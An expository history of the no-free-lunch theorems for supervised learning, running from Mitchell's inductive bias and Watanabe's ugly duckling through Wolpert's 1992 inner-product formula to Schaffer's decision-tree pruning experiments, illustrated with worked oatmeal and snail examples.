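# The Wolpert and Schaffer no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning: origins, statements and early reception

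## Supervised learning and the problem of unseen cases

The no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning are mathematical results about the limits of learning from examples. David Wolpert, who worked at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute, and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer proved them between 1992 and 1996. Roughly, if every rule that might govern the data counts equally, every learning algorithm does equally well on average on cases it has not seen before. With two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described how good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, drew a consequence that many researchers found hard to accept. Over all possible rules, a standard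 method for choosing among algorithms does better no more often than its reverse, which chooses the algorithm that the standard method ranks worst.

Opinions of the theorems differ widely. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes two computer scientists who rank them "among the most important theorems in statistical learning". It also quotes a philosopher who reads them as a radical form of David Hume's doubt that past cases give any reason for expectations about future ones. The mathematics is mostly counting, and an example with eight possible inputs shows nearly all of it.

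### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning is the task of working out a rule from examples labelled with the right answers. CIFAR-10, for example, contains 60,000 small images, each belonging to one of ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A program receives some of the images with their classes and has to return a rule that sorts new images correctly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the more everyday example of someone who buys mangoes at the Groningen market, notes the colour and softness of each, eats them, and wants to predict whether the next mango will be good.

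The input is what one knows about a case before predicting, such as the pixels of an image or the colour and softness of a mango. Each separate item in an input is an attribute. The label is the answer to predict. The target function, or target, is the true rule that links each input to its label. It may be partly random, since two mangoes of the same colour and softness may taste different. A training set is a collection of inputs with their labels. A learning algorithm takes a training set and returns a guess at the target.

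In this set-up, the algorithm's guess depends on the training set alone, as *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers* (Grossman, Knill and Wolpert, 1995) makes explicit in its formalism. The algorithm therefore makes the same guess for any two targets that produce the same training set, however much they differ elsewhere.

The simplest way to score a guess is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average loss on the training set is the training error. It is easy to compute and to make small, but a small training error can be weak evidence of accuracy on unseen cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The training set has three examples: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Most people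 would guess that every number goes to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the three examples just as well, and it gives 9 for 0.

The second formula is usually criticized for coming from too large a family. The family contains all 130,321 formulas with powers of x up to the third, and for any three examples, 19 of these formulas fit perfectly. A perfect fit from this family is therefore no evidence that a formula will predict new cases well. Statisticians call it overfitting when a guess matches the training set very well but does worse on new cases. The opposite failure, underfitting, happens when the family is so narrow that none of its members is close to the target. However, modern neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that current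 appeals to simplicity do not yet explain why.

Since training error is a poor guide to performance on unseen cases, practitioners usually hold some examples back. They train the algorithm on the rest, count its mistakes on the held-out examples, and often repeat the procedure with a different portion held out each time. In cross-validation, they do this for every candidate algorithm and keep the one with the smallest held-out error. Wolpert used the opposite rule, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm with the largest held-out error, to test whether anyone could prove that cross-validation is better.

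### Two ways to measure error on new cases

*Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two measures of a classifier's error on new cases. The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a case drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, whether or not its input was in the training set. The off-training-set (OTS) error is the probability that it mislabels such a case given that the input was not in the training set.

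Suppose a guess is a lookup table that returns the recorded label for every input in the training set and an arbitrary label for any other input. If the labels have no randomness, half of new cases repeat a training input, and the table is wrong on 40 percent of the rest, then its i.i.d. error is 20 percent and its OTS error is 40 percent. Roos and colleagues prove that the gap between the two errors cannot exceed the probability that a new case repeats an old input, so the distinction hardly matters when repeats almost never happen. Of the 17 public data sets they examined, eight had no repeated inputs, while a set of 2,385 internet advertisements had 441 repetitions.

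Most of learning theory uses i.i.d. error, but the no-free-lunch theorems use off-training-set (OTS) error because, according to Grossman and colleagues, an algorithm can lower its i.i.d. error simply by memorizing the training set. Researchers later disputed whether this reason justifies the choice.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright, and whether it reeks. These three yes/no attributes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. If the attributes completely determine the taste, a target is a list of eight labels, one for each kind of bowl, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists.

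The eater has tried six of the eight kinds, and none was tasty. The two untried kinds are the hot, bright bowls, one odourless and one reeking. The six results don't determine the labels of these two, so there are four possible targets, in which neither bowl is tasty, only the reeking one is, only the odourless one is, or both are. Whatever algorithm the eater uses, its guess assigns one of four pairs of labels to the untried bowls, so one table covers every algorithm. In the table, N means not tasty and T means tasty, the odourless bowl's label comes first, and each entry is the share of the two bowls that the guess gets wrong.

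| Guess | Truth N, N | Truth N, T | Truth T, N | Truth T, T | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T, T | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every row contains the same four numbers in a different order, because each guess is entirely right for one target, half right for two, and entirely wrong for one. Each row therefore averages 1/2. An algorithm that picks its guess at random also averages 1/2, since its results are a mixture of the rows.

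The result does not depend on the first six bowls being bad. Their labels could have followed any of 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and an algorithm may respond differently to each. Each pattern leaves four possible targets, on which the algorithm's errors are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in some order. Its average error over all 256 targets is therefore also 1/2.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the general statement and call its proof "immediate by counting". If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the training set covers m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the training set. For any unseen input and any label, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give that label to that input. (In the oatmeal case these numbers are 4 and 2.) Any prediction is therefore right for one in k of these functions, so the average OTS error of every algorithm is 1 − 1/k, or 9/10 for a problem with ten classes.

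The tie depends on leaving the six tried bowls out of the score. If all eight kinds are equally likely tomorrow and the guesses are scored by i.i.d. error, which counts the tried kinds too, the algorithms no longer tie. One that remembers the six labels can err only on the two untried kinds, so its average error is 2/8 × 1/2 = 1/8. One that reverses every label in its training set has an average error of 6/8 + 1/8 = 7/8.

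This count is the core of the later theorems. Wolpert and Schaffer extended it to input spaces of any finite size, to targets with randomness in them, and to several ways of averaging, but all algorithms come out equal for the same reason as in the table. When every target has the same weight, every label is equally common at an unseen input, whatever the training set was. Critics later attacked this premise of equal weight. Against any particular target, algorithms can differ as much as possible. If the hot, bright bowls are in fact bad, the guess N, N makes no mistakes, while the guess T, T is wrong every time.

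### Why a learner needs a bias

Most people who had eaten six bad bowls would expect the remaining two to be bad. All four targets fit the six results perfectly, so the results do not support that expectation over the alternatives. The preference must come from the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes an algorithm prefer one guess to another when both fit the data equally well.

The term "bias" in this sense goes back to Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, and his 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, credits Mitchell with the first clear statement of the problem in machine learning. Mitchell thought of learning as elimination, in which the learner starts with all the rules it can express and strikes out each one that conflicts with a training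 example. It can then label a new case with confidence if the surviving rules agree about it. Mitchell concluded that a learner that can express every possible rule, and that tests rules only for consistency with the examples, can never classify anything beyond the examples it was given.

Changing any surviving rule's label at one unseen input produces another surviving rule, because no training example covers that input. With two labels, the surviving rules therefore form pairs that differ only on that input, and the vote is always an exact tie. In the oatmeal example, the four surviving rules split two against two over each untried bowl. Mitchell inferred that the power to generalize comes from the biases, and that researchers should make them explicit and study them.

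A bias can break the tie by restricting the rules that an algorithm may return, or by ranking them. A learner might be restricted to rules that look at one attribute at most. There are eight of these: two for each attribute, plus "always tasty" and "never tasty". Only "never tasty" fits the six bad bowls, so the learner predicts that both remaining bowls are bad. A restriction does not always break the tie, however. Rules that join conditions with "and", such as "tasty if hot and bright and not reeking", make up only 28 of the 256 targets (counting "never tasty" as one of them), yet they include all four targets that fit the six bowls. A learner with that restriction alone still cannot choose among the four. If it also prefers the shortest rule, it returns "never tasty".

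The bias can still be wrong. If only hot, bright bowls are tasty, the one-attribute learner is wrong about both untried bowls, and it could not produce the right rule however much more data it had.

Learning theory favours small families of rules, but this preference cannot pick the bias, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with their number example. The straight-line formulas, which include "every number goes to itself", form a family of 361. The strange cubic formula that sends 0 to 9 also belongs to a family of 361, formed by keeping its two leading terms, x³ − 4x², and letting the rest vary. The cubic family looks rigged and the straight lines do not, but the two families are the same size, so that judgment has to come from something other than the count.

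Experience with earlier problems does not help a learner that starts with no assumptions either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single example whose "label" is a whole function. The same counting argument then shows that, after any number of solved problems, every function remains equally common as the answer to the next. They add a toy model of evolution, in which each creature in a vast population computes one fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day, the creatures that answer that day's question wrongly die. After three days, every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 answers correctly when a new number comes up on the fourth day, which is the chance rate. Selection produces creatures that do better than this only if the starting population was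 biased in a helpful direction. They think real populations were, because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones, but this is a claim about physics that does not follow from the counting argument.

### The ugly duckling

In his 1969 book *Knowing and Guessing*, Satosi Watanabe had already challenged a natural objection to this argument, that the untried bowls resemble the tried ones and similar things tend to have similar labels. His "theorem of the ugly duckling" states that any two distinct objects have the same number of properties in common. By that measure, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

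If a property is identified with the group of objects that have it, any two distinct objects share the same number of properties. Take three birds, swan A, swan B and a duckling. There are eight possible groups: the empty one, three with a single bird, three with a pair, and one with all three. The two swans belong together in two groups, the pair {swan A, swan B} and the group of all three. Swan A and the duckling also belong together in two, the pair {swan A, duckling} and the group of all three. Counting shared groups therefore gives "being a swan", which the two swans share, the same weight as "being either swan A or the duckling", which swan A and the duckling share. With n objects, any two of them share 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because each of the other n − 2 objects may be in the group or out of it.

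The philosopher Nelson Goodman published this version of the count in 1972. It assumes that every group of objects corresponds to a property, which many philosophers deny, so Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, prefers an argument about predicates, the phrases that can be true of a thing.

The theorem applies directly to learning, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald list it as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results. A target with two labels defines a group, the tasty bowls, so the 256 targets correspond to the 256 possible groups of the eight kinds of bowl. For any two kinds, both are tasty in 64 targets, neither is in 64, and exactly one is in the other 128. These counts are the same whether the two kinds differ only in smell or in all three attributes. If all targets are weighted equally, the similarity of two different kinds of bowl therefore carries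 no information about whether their labels match.

The obvious repair is to count some properties as more important than others, and Blumson defends a version in which resemblance depends on shared properties weighted by how natural or important they are. That looks right as an account of resemblance, but for a learner the weights are an inductive bias, which the data do not supply. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later grouped the duckling with Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date cannot be both. Watanabe proved a general theorem that covers both puzzles and traced them to language and logic.

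### The state of the question in 1990

By the end of the 1980s researchers had begun to apply such counts to actual algorithms. Learning theorists usually asked how many examples an algorithm needs in order to learn any rule in a given family. Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, instead asked how many rules an algorithm can learn from a given number of examples. An algorithm counts as learning a rule if, for a large fixed share of the possible training sets of that size, its guess mislabels at most a small share of all inputs. Dietterich tested three algorithms on all 256 rules over three yes/no attributes. They were a classical method that builds "and" rules, the decision-tree program ID3, and a neural network trained by back-propagation. Each learned only a small fraction of the rules, even ID3, which people had inferred could learn any of them because a decision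 tree can represent them all.

Dietterich then proved an upper limit on how many rules any algorithm can learn. In an example with eight possible inputs and 256 possible rules, each training set contains four inputs, and an algorithm learns a rule if its guess has at most one mistake for at least nine-tenths of the training sets. Each choice of four inputs has 16 possible patterns of labels. The algorithm makes one guess per pattern, and at most five of the rules that fit the pattern are within one mistake of that guess, so it succeeds on at most 16 × 5 = 80 rules per choice of inputs. Since a learned rule requires success on nine-tenths of the choices, the algorithm can learn at most 80 / 0.9 rules, which rounds down to 88 of the 256.

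That limits every algorithm but does not make them equal. In the experiment, the method that builds "and" rules came out ahead, though Dietterich warned against concluding that it was the better algorithm. An algorithm scores higher on this measure if its successes are concentrated on the same few rules than if they are spread across many, so two algorithms can have the same average error on unseen inputs and still score differently.

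In a survey of the field in May 1990, Buntine called it a myth that an adequate theory of bias already existed. Nobody could say where the bias for a particular application should come from, or whether some biases are good in every domain. Buntine also called it a myth that universal learning algorithms perform well on any application, and maintained that a method chosen and adapted for the application can always beat them. This was an informed opinion, not supported by a theorem. Mitchell's argument covered only a learner with no bias, and every algorithm in use had some bias. One bias, perhaps a preference for simple rules or the use of cross-validation, might still have been better than others over the whole range of targets. Settling that required proving a general result that compared all algorithms.

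## Wolpert's 1992 paper on training error and generalization

In the same year as Buntine's survey, Wolpert's *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization* tried to build a theory of learning from examples that would apply to any subject matter. Wolpert, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, came to the problem through neural networks, but most of the usual reasons for interest in them did not impress him. In his view, they had made no substantial new predictions about the brain that laboratory work later confirmed, and they had supplied no new principles for building intelligent machines. He thought Hopfield networks, which recall stored patterns, promised at most to speed up something computers could already do. He took seriously only the ability to generalize, which some networks showed by giving reasonable answers to inputs that were not in their training examples.

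Wolpert thought artificial intelligence needed the ability to generalize, because nobody can write down in advance everything an intelligent system should do. The system has to extend a core of given behaviour to new cases, which deduction alone cannot do. But he disliked how researchers studied this ability. They built an algorithm, tried it on problems whose answers they already knew, and relied partly on luck to find a good one. He proposed instead to start by stating what a good learning algorithm should do, and then to work out mathematically which algorithms, if any, do it.

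### What the 1990 framework assumed

By design, the framework leaves out what the inputs and outputs mean. Wolpert (1990) restated its assumptions in the second half of the work. A learning algorithm is an infinite list of continuous functions, one for each size of training set. Each function takes the training examples and a test input and returns a guess. The order of the examples makes no difference. The data contain no noise, and the algorithm has to reproduce them exactly, so it returns the recorded label for any input in the training set.

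Since a vast number of algorithms satisfy these conditions, Wolpert looked for further ones that would single out the best. One was "self-guessing": an algorithm that receives only part of the training set should correctly guess the rest, which is close to the idea behind cross-validation. Another was a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. Neither succeeded. Any set of conditions that includes self-guessing turned out to be either too weak to single out one algorithm or too strong for any algorithm to satisfy, and nobody knew how to choose the most reasonable measure of simplicity without considering a particular kind of problem. Even so, algorithms that he designed with such conditions in mind beat back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in several tests. They also beat NETtalk, a network that had learned to read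 English aloud. He concluded that the neural networks of the time were poor at generalizing.

Wolpert also answered critics who had pointed out that no definition of "good" generalization can guarantee the right answer in an arbitrary real situation. He agreed, and compared searching for a learning algorithm to choosing a strategy for a series of different games. No strategy is best in every game, so a player looks for one that does as well as possible over a wide variety of them. People constantly guess beyond their evidence without any assurance of being right, and they do it surprisingly well.

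That reply depends on which games the player will meet. In another paper of the same year, on Occam's razor and "convergent guessing", Wolpert (1990) was more cautious, holding that the usefulness of such principles depends on the problems that come up in our universe and that perhaps nobody can prove it from first principles. The paper linked a form of Occam's razor to how an algorithm behaves as its data grow. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) later summarized the result by saying that one can justify that form of the razor by assuming only that the algorithm does better on average as it receives more data. Though mild, this is still an assumption about the world.

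### The claim about fit

The 1990 framework required every algorithm to reproduce its training set. In 1992, Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* examined whether fitting the training set is a reason to expect accuracy on other examples. In-sample testing means checking a guess against the training examples. Wolpert proved that a priori reasoning, meaning logic and probability theory with no assumption about which targets the world contains, cannot justify a correlation between fit on the training set and error off it.

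Wolpert argued that deriving the claim that guesses which fit their training sets often predict new cases well requires an assumption about the physical universe, and he wanted to write that assumption down. He did not deny that such guesses often do predict well.

Wolpert's analysis required a new formalism, an early form of what he later called the extended Bayesian formalism. It assigns probabilities to combinations of a target f, a hypothesis h (the algorithm's guess) and a training set d. Both f and h may be partly random, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this extra generality does not affect the tie between algorithms.

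Wolpert's set-up differs from ordinary Bayesian statistics in giving h its own distribution. A Bayesian starts with a prior over targets, updates it on the data, and chooses the guess with the smallest expected error. If the Bayesian calculates that error using the same prior, the calculation cannot reveal that the prior is wrong. For example, a Bayesian who is 90 percent sure that the next bowl of oatmeal will be bad predicts "not tasty" and expects to be wrong 10 percent of the time. If bowls like this one are in fact tasty 90 percent of the time, the real error rate is 90 percent. With separate distributions for f and h, one can calculate both error rates. Wolpert presented this as an advantage of the formalism, and argued that most other learning frameworks, including the conventional Bayesian one, were special cases of it.

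### The inner-product formula

The formula for expected error follows from the triples in a few lines. The version below uses the notation of Wolpert's 2020 account, where he credits the proof to a chapter he published in 1995.

Fix a training set d. The probability that the target is f and the guess is h is

P(f, h | d) = P(f | d) × P(h | f, d).

Since the guess depends on the training set alone, P(h | f, d) equals P(h | d). This gives

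P(f, h | d) = P(f | d) × P(h | d).

Let C(f, h, d) be the OTS error of the guess h when the target is f. The expected error is the error of every possible pair, weighted by the probability of the pair:

E(C | d) = Σ P(h | d) × C(f, h, d) × P(f | d),

where the sum runs over all targets f and all guesses h.

P(h | d) describes the learning algorithm completely and contains nothing about the world, while P(f | d) describes only the world. By Bayes's theorem, P(f | d) is proportional to P(d | f) × P(f), the probability that the target f would produce these data times the prior probability of f. P(h | d) and P(f | d) are both vectors, or lists of numbers, and the formula combines them into a single number using the matrix C between them. C gives the penalty for each possible guess under each possible truth. The oatmeal table, with its four guesses and four truths, is one such matrix.

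A Euclidean inner product multiplies each entry of one vector by the corresponding entry of the other and adds the results. With a matrix in between, every entry of one vector can multiply every entry of the other, which is why Wolpert spoke of a non-Euclidean inner product. The term is a little loose here, because mathematicians usually also require that the product of any nonzero vector with itself be positive, and a matrix of errors does not satisfy this. The 2020 version of the formula gives the probability of each possible value of the error, not just the average.

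### Good and bad alignment with two targets

Wolpert says that an algorithm that does well is "aligned" with the world. For the smallest example, suppose the eater has now tried seven of the eight kinds of oatmeal, all seven were bad, and only the hot, bright, reeking kind remains. Two targets fit the data: "all bad", in which the last kind is also bad, and "one good", in which it is tasty.

The world's vector gives the probabilities of these two targets, say (0.9, 0.1). A randomized algorithm, such as a neural network that starts from random settings, might guess "all bad" in 80 percent of its runs and "one good" in the rest, so its vector is (0.8, 0.2). It errs when its guess differs from the target, so its expected error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. An algorithm with the vector (0.2, 0.8) has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The table gives the errors of both algorithms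 in three different worlds.

| World's vector (all bad, one good) | Error of the (0.8, 0.2) algorithm | Error of the (0.2, 0.8) algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Alignment does not mean that the two vectors are equal. In the first world, an algorithm with the same vector as the world, (0.9, 0.1), would err 18 percent of the time, while one that always guessed "all bad" would err only 10 percent.

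The same example shows that the link between fit and prediction depends on the world's vector. The seven tried bowls give the same results in all three worlds. The fixed guess "never tasty" is right about all seven, and the fixed guess "always tasty" is wrong about all seven. In the first world, "never tasty" has an error of 0.1 on the untried bowl and "always tasty" has an error of 0.9, so the guess that fits the data also predicts better. In the second world the two errors are swapped, so the guess that fits the data predicts worse. In the third world both errors are 0.5, so fit is irrelevant to prediction.

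### The maximum-entropy universe

The third row of the table is a small case of a maximum-entropy universe, in which every possible target is equally likely. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For the 256 oatmeal targets, the maximum is 8 bits, the same as for eight tosses of a fair coin. Making all targets equally likely is equivalent to choosing the label of each kind of bowl by a separate fair coin toss, so knowing the first six or seven labels does not help predict the others.

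With the formula, the general proof is short. In a maximum-entropy universe, P(f) is the same for every target. The other factor in the world's vector, P(d | f), depends only on how f labels the training inputs, as long as the target doesn't influence which inputs appear in the training set. Two targets that agree on the training inputs are therefore equally probable both before and after the data. The count from the oatmeal table then applies, and every guess has the same expected OTS error. The calculation doesn't use the guess's labels on the training inputs, so its training error can be 0 or 100 percent without changing the result. Noise in the recorded labels changes P(d | f), but P(d | f) still depends only on how f labels the training inputs, so the proof still holds.

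Logic and probability theory alone cannot prove that good fit leads to low off-training-set error. Such a proof would have to hold in every universe they permit, including a maximum-entropy universe, where good fit does not lead to low error. The argument does not depend on how likely a maximum-entropy universe is. Wolpert concluded only that it cannot be ruled out a priori, so anyone who relies on fit is assuming that we do not live in one.

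A researcher also cannot rule it out by pointing to good results so far. Wolpert later explained why by treating the inputs as ways to set up an experiment and the labels as the outcomes. The target is then a set of physical laws, in effect a description of a universe, and the guess is a scientist's theory. If two universes would have produced the same experimental record, the scientist cannot tell from that record which one is real. In the oatmeal example, a person cannot tell from seven bad bowls which row of the table applies.

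Predicting from one day to the next works no better in such a universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone guessing on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Across the eight possible histories, any rule makes no errors in one, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one.

The result is in tension with Wolpert's 1990 programme. He had defined a system's general intelligence by how many combinations of a new task and limited information it handles well, and how well it handles them. If every conceivable task of predicting unseen labels counted equally, no system could score higher than any other. The "wide variety" of games in his reply to the critics must then mean the variety that people actually meet, which mathematics does not determine.

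The 1992 argument requires only that a world in which nothing can be learned is possible, so it is not refuted by the later objection that equal weighting assumes such a world. Pointing out that real targets are surely not all equally likely is not enough either, because fit is misleading in the world (0.1, 0.9), which is also not uniform. Wolpert made the same point about algorithms that search for the best value of a function. Evidence that the real distribution is uneven is not enough to justify choosing an algorithm; one has to argue for a distribution that favours it.

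Accounts differ on whether the 1992 paper already contains a no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find an earlier version of the results in Wolpert's work of that year, while Wolpert dates the first of the theorems to 1996. The 1992 paper's main claim is about how fit to the training data relates to generalization error, whereas his 1996 paper compares any two algorithms. But the step between them is small, because in a universe where fit is irrelevant to error, every algorithm also has the same expected error.

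### Back-propagation and practice

Wolpert's example of a method that relies on the hidden assumption was back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its error on the training set. That part needs no assumption, because anyone can compute the training error. The assumption enters when someone uses the trained network on new inputs, taking the fall in training error as evidence of how well it will perform on them. The same is true of any algorithm that fits a function to data.

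In Wolpert's formula, any change to a practitioner's method changes only the algorithm's vector, and it helps if it aligns that vector better with the world's. He did not tell practitioners to stop fitting. He listed practical questions that his formalism could treat in this way, including over-training, the need to limit the number of adjustable parameters, unrepresentative training sets, and when cross-validation works. He also listed regularizers, which are penalties that steer an algorithm towards, for example, smoother guesses.

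One example is over-training, in which a network overfits because it trains for too long. A common remedy is to stop early. In terms of the formula, each further round of training moves the algorithm's vector slightly. Whether the OTS error then falls or rises depends on where the world's vector lies, which cannot be determined from the training error. Early stopping helps on problems where the extra rounds lead away from the likely targets, but reduces accuracy on others.

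Under the formula, the 1990 victories over NETtalk and back-propagation are evidence that Wolpert's algorithms were better aligned with the problems in those tests. They do not show that neural networks generalize poorly overall, a claim that has no meaning under the formula until someone specifies which targets are likely.

Alignment can, however, come from long experience. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. He roughly guesses that researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and presumably their algorithms now suit the kinds of instance that interest them. Ideally, he argues, a designer would first write down how likely each problem is and then calculate the best algorithm for that distribution. In practice, designers mostly rely on informal arguments, so they don't state the distribution that would justify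 their choice.

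## Schaffer's experiments on overfitting and his conservation law

Cullen Schaffer, at Hunter College in New York, studied decision trees, which predict a label through a series of questions about the attributes, such as whether a bowl is hot and, if it is, whether its colour is bright. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which gives the label. A program grows the tree from the training set by finding the question that separates the labels best, dividing the examples according to the answer, and repeating this within each group. When some recorded labels are wrong, a tree that grows as far as it can will fit the wrong labels too. The usual remedy is pruning, which removes branches that add little accuracy and is the counterpart of stopping a neural network early. By the early 1990s few researchers grew trees without some such safeguard, and many regarded it as a statistical improvement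 that raises accuracy on new cases whatever the problem.

Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, argued that pruning is only an inductive bias, a preference for small trees, which helps on some problems and hurts on others. He illustrated this with an unfair coin. Someone flips it several times and predicts that the next flip will show whichever side came up more often. If they instead predict heads whenever heads made up at least a third of the flips, they do better with coins that favour heads and worse with other coins. If they double the number of flips, a correct prediction becomes more likely for any unfair coin. Schaffer thought that pruning was like the lower threshold for heads, but that researchers had treated it like the extra flips.

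### Pruned and unpruned trees

His experiments compared two strategies that begin by growing the same large tree. The naive strategy uses that tree as it is. The sophisticated strategy follows CART, a widely respected tree program by Leo Breiman and three colleagues. It prunes the tree by repeatedly cutting the branch that adds the least training accuracy per leaf, which gives a sequence of smaller trees. It then uses cross-validation, holding out a different tenth of the training set each time, to estimate how much pruning will give the best predictions. If the best amount is none, both strategies return the same tree. Schaffer was therefore testing whether using the data to decide how much to prune improves predictions, not just whether small trees predict better than large ones.

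The inputs had five attributes, A1 to A5, each true or false with equal probability, so there were 32 possible inputs. Schaffer labeled each input with the target's value, then flipped the label with a fixed probability to imitate noise. Each experiment had 25 trials, each with a new training set of 50 cases. Because he had chosen the target, he could calculate each tree's exact accuracy on new cases. With 10 percent of labels flipped, no tree can be more than 90 percent accurate.

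He used four kinds of target. One was A1. Another was true if A1 was true or if A2 and A3 both were. The third, parity, was true if an odd number of the five attributes were true. For the fourth, he drew a new target at random in every trial from all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible ones. The table gives some of the results, with accuracies averaged over only the trials in which the two strategies' trees differed in accuracy.

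| Target | Labels flipped | Trials that differed | Won by unpruned tree | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, sophisticated strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 18 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.900 |
| A1 or (A2 and A3) | 10% | 17 | 1 | 0.796 | 0.854 |
| Parity | 10% | 5 | 5 | 0.645 | 0.595 |
| Parity | 25% | 17 | 17 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| Random | 10% | 5 | 4 | 0.790 | 0.745 |
| Random | 25% | 13 | 12 | 0.609 | 0.554 |

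With the target A1, the sophisticated strategy recovered the exact target in 22 of the 25 trials and the naive one in only four. Results like this had made pruning popular. The result reverses with parity as the target, because a preference for small trees then favors incorrect trees. Changing any one attribute changes the label, so a correct tree must test all five attributes on every path and needs 32 leaves.

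Five wins out of five is weak evidence, since two evenly matched strategies would produce it one time in 32. But Schaffer ran the parity experiment at six error rates, from 5 to 30 percent, and the unpruned tree won 55 of the 58 trials in which the two strategies differed. With random targets it won 53 of 60. The losses from pruning were modest, averaging between about 1 and 5 percentage points over all 25 trials.

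Pruning is usually justified on the grounds that data are noisy, but more label noise did not help it here. On the parity problem, the two strategies disagreed more often as the error rate rose, and the unpruned tree continued to outperform the pruned one. The gap must eventually close, because neither strategy can do better than chance when half the labels are wrong.

### How the description of the inputs matters

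Schaffer next kept the targets and changed only how the inputs were described. Let B1 be the same as A1, and let each later attribute Bi, for i from 2 to 5, record whether an odd number of the attributes A1 to Ai are true. The B attributes identify an input just as well as the A attributes do. In this description the parity target is B5, so a tree with one question represents it exactly, and pruning helps as much as it did with A1.

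Schaffer also showed the reverse, using the easy target A1. For each trial, he randomly picked one of the 32! possible ways of recoding the 32 inputs. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the pruned and unpruned trees differed in accuracy in seven trials, and the unpruned tree was more accurate in all seven (0.655 against 0.602). Whether a tree is small depends on which attributes people chose to record, so a bias towards small trees also assumes that those attributes were well chosen.

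Pruning can still help after recoding, because recoding cannot change how many of the 32 inputs have the label "true". With 28 "true" labels, a small tree is nearly right under almost any encoding, and pruning gained 7.9 percentage points in the trials where the results differed. With all 32 labels "true", it gained 13.9 points.

Errors in the attributes, unlike errors in the labels, can favour pruning, but the form of the errors matters. Schaffer tried three versions with random targets and 20 percent of labels flipped. In all three, every attribute value had a 20 percent chance of being wrong. When he flipped the values independently, the sophisticated strategy won 14 of the 20 trials in which the two strategies differed. When he flipped all five values of an input together, it won eight of 15. When he replaced entire inputs with random ones, the unpruned tree won 11 of 14. The trees' average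 accuracies were close in the first two versions. With 25 trials each, the experiments can show at most the direction of the effect, and sometimes not even that.

### The snail problem

In an earlier paper, *When Does Overfitting Decrease Prediction Accuracy in Induced Decision Trees* (1991), Schaffer explained why the two kinds of error act so differently. He reduced the question to what he believed was its smallest case. A fictitious kind of snail has either one horn or two. Two one-horned snails prefer apple mash to banana mash, and one two-horned snail prefers banana. The task is to predict what the next two-horned snail will prefer. The simple strategy pools all three snails and predicts apple. The complex strategy considers the two kinds separately and predicts banana, based on a single snail.

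Let p₁ be the probability that a one-horned snail prefers apple, and p₂ the same probability for a two-horned snail. Every possible world is a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. Schaffer calculated that if p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8, the simple strategy is right 57.3 percent of the time and the complex one 56.0 percent, averaged over the training sets of three on which they disagree. The simple strategy is more accurate near the diagonal where p₁ = p₂, because the two kinds of snail have similar preferences and pooling them gives more data. The complex strategy is more accurate over most of the square.

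If every point in the square is equally likely, the complex strategy is also better on average. For the three snails above, Bayes's theorem gives an expected value of 3/4 for p₁ and 1/3 for p₂. With both kinds of snail weighted equally, the complex strategy has an expected accuracy of 17/24, compared with 13/24 for the simple strategy. Schaffer pointed out that averaging evenly over the square implicitly assumes p₁ and p₂ are independent, so that one-horned snails provide no information about two-horned ones.

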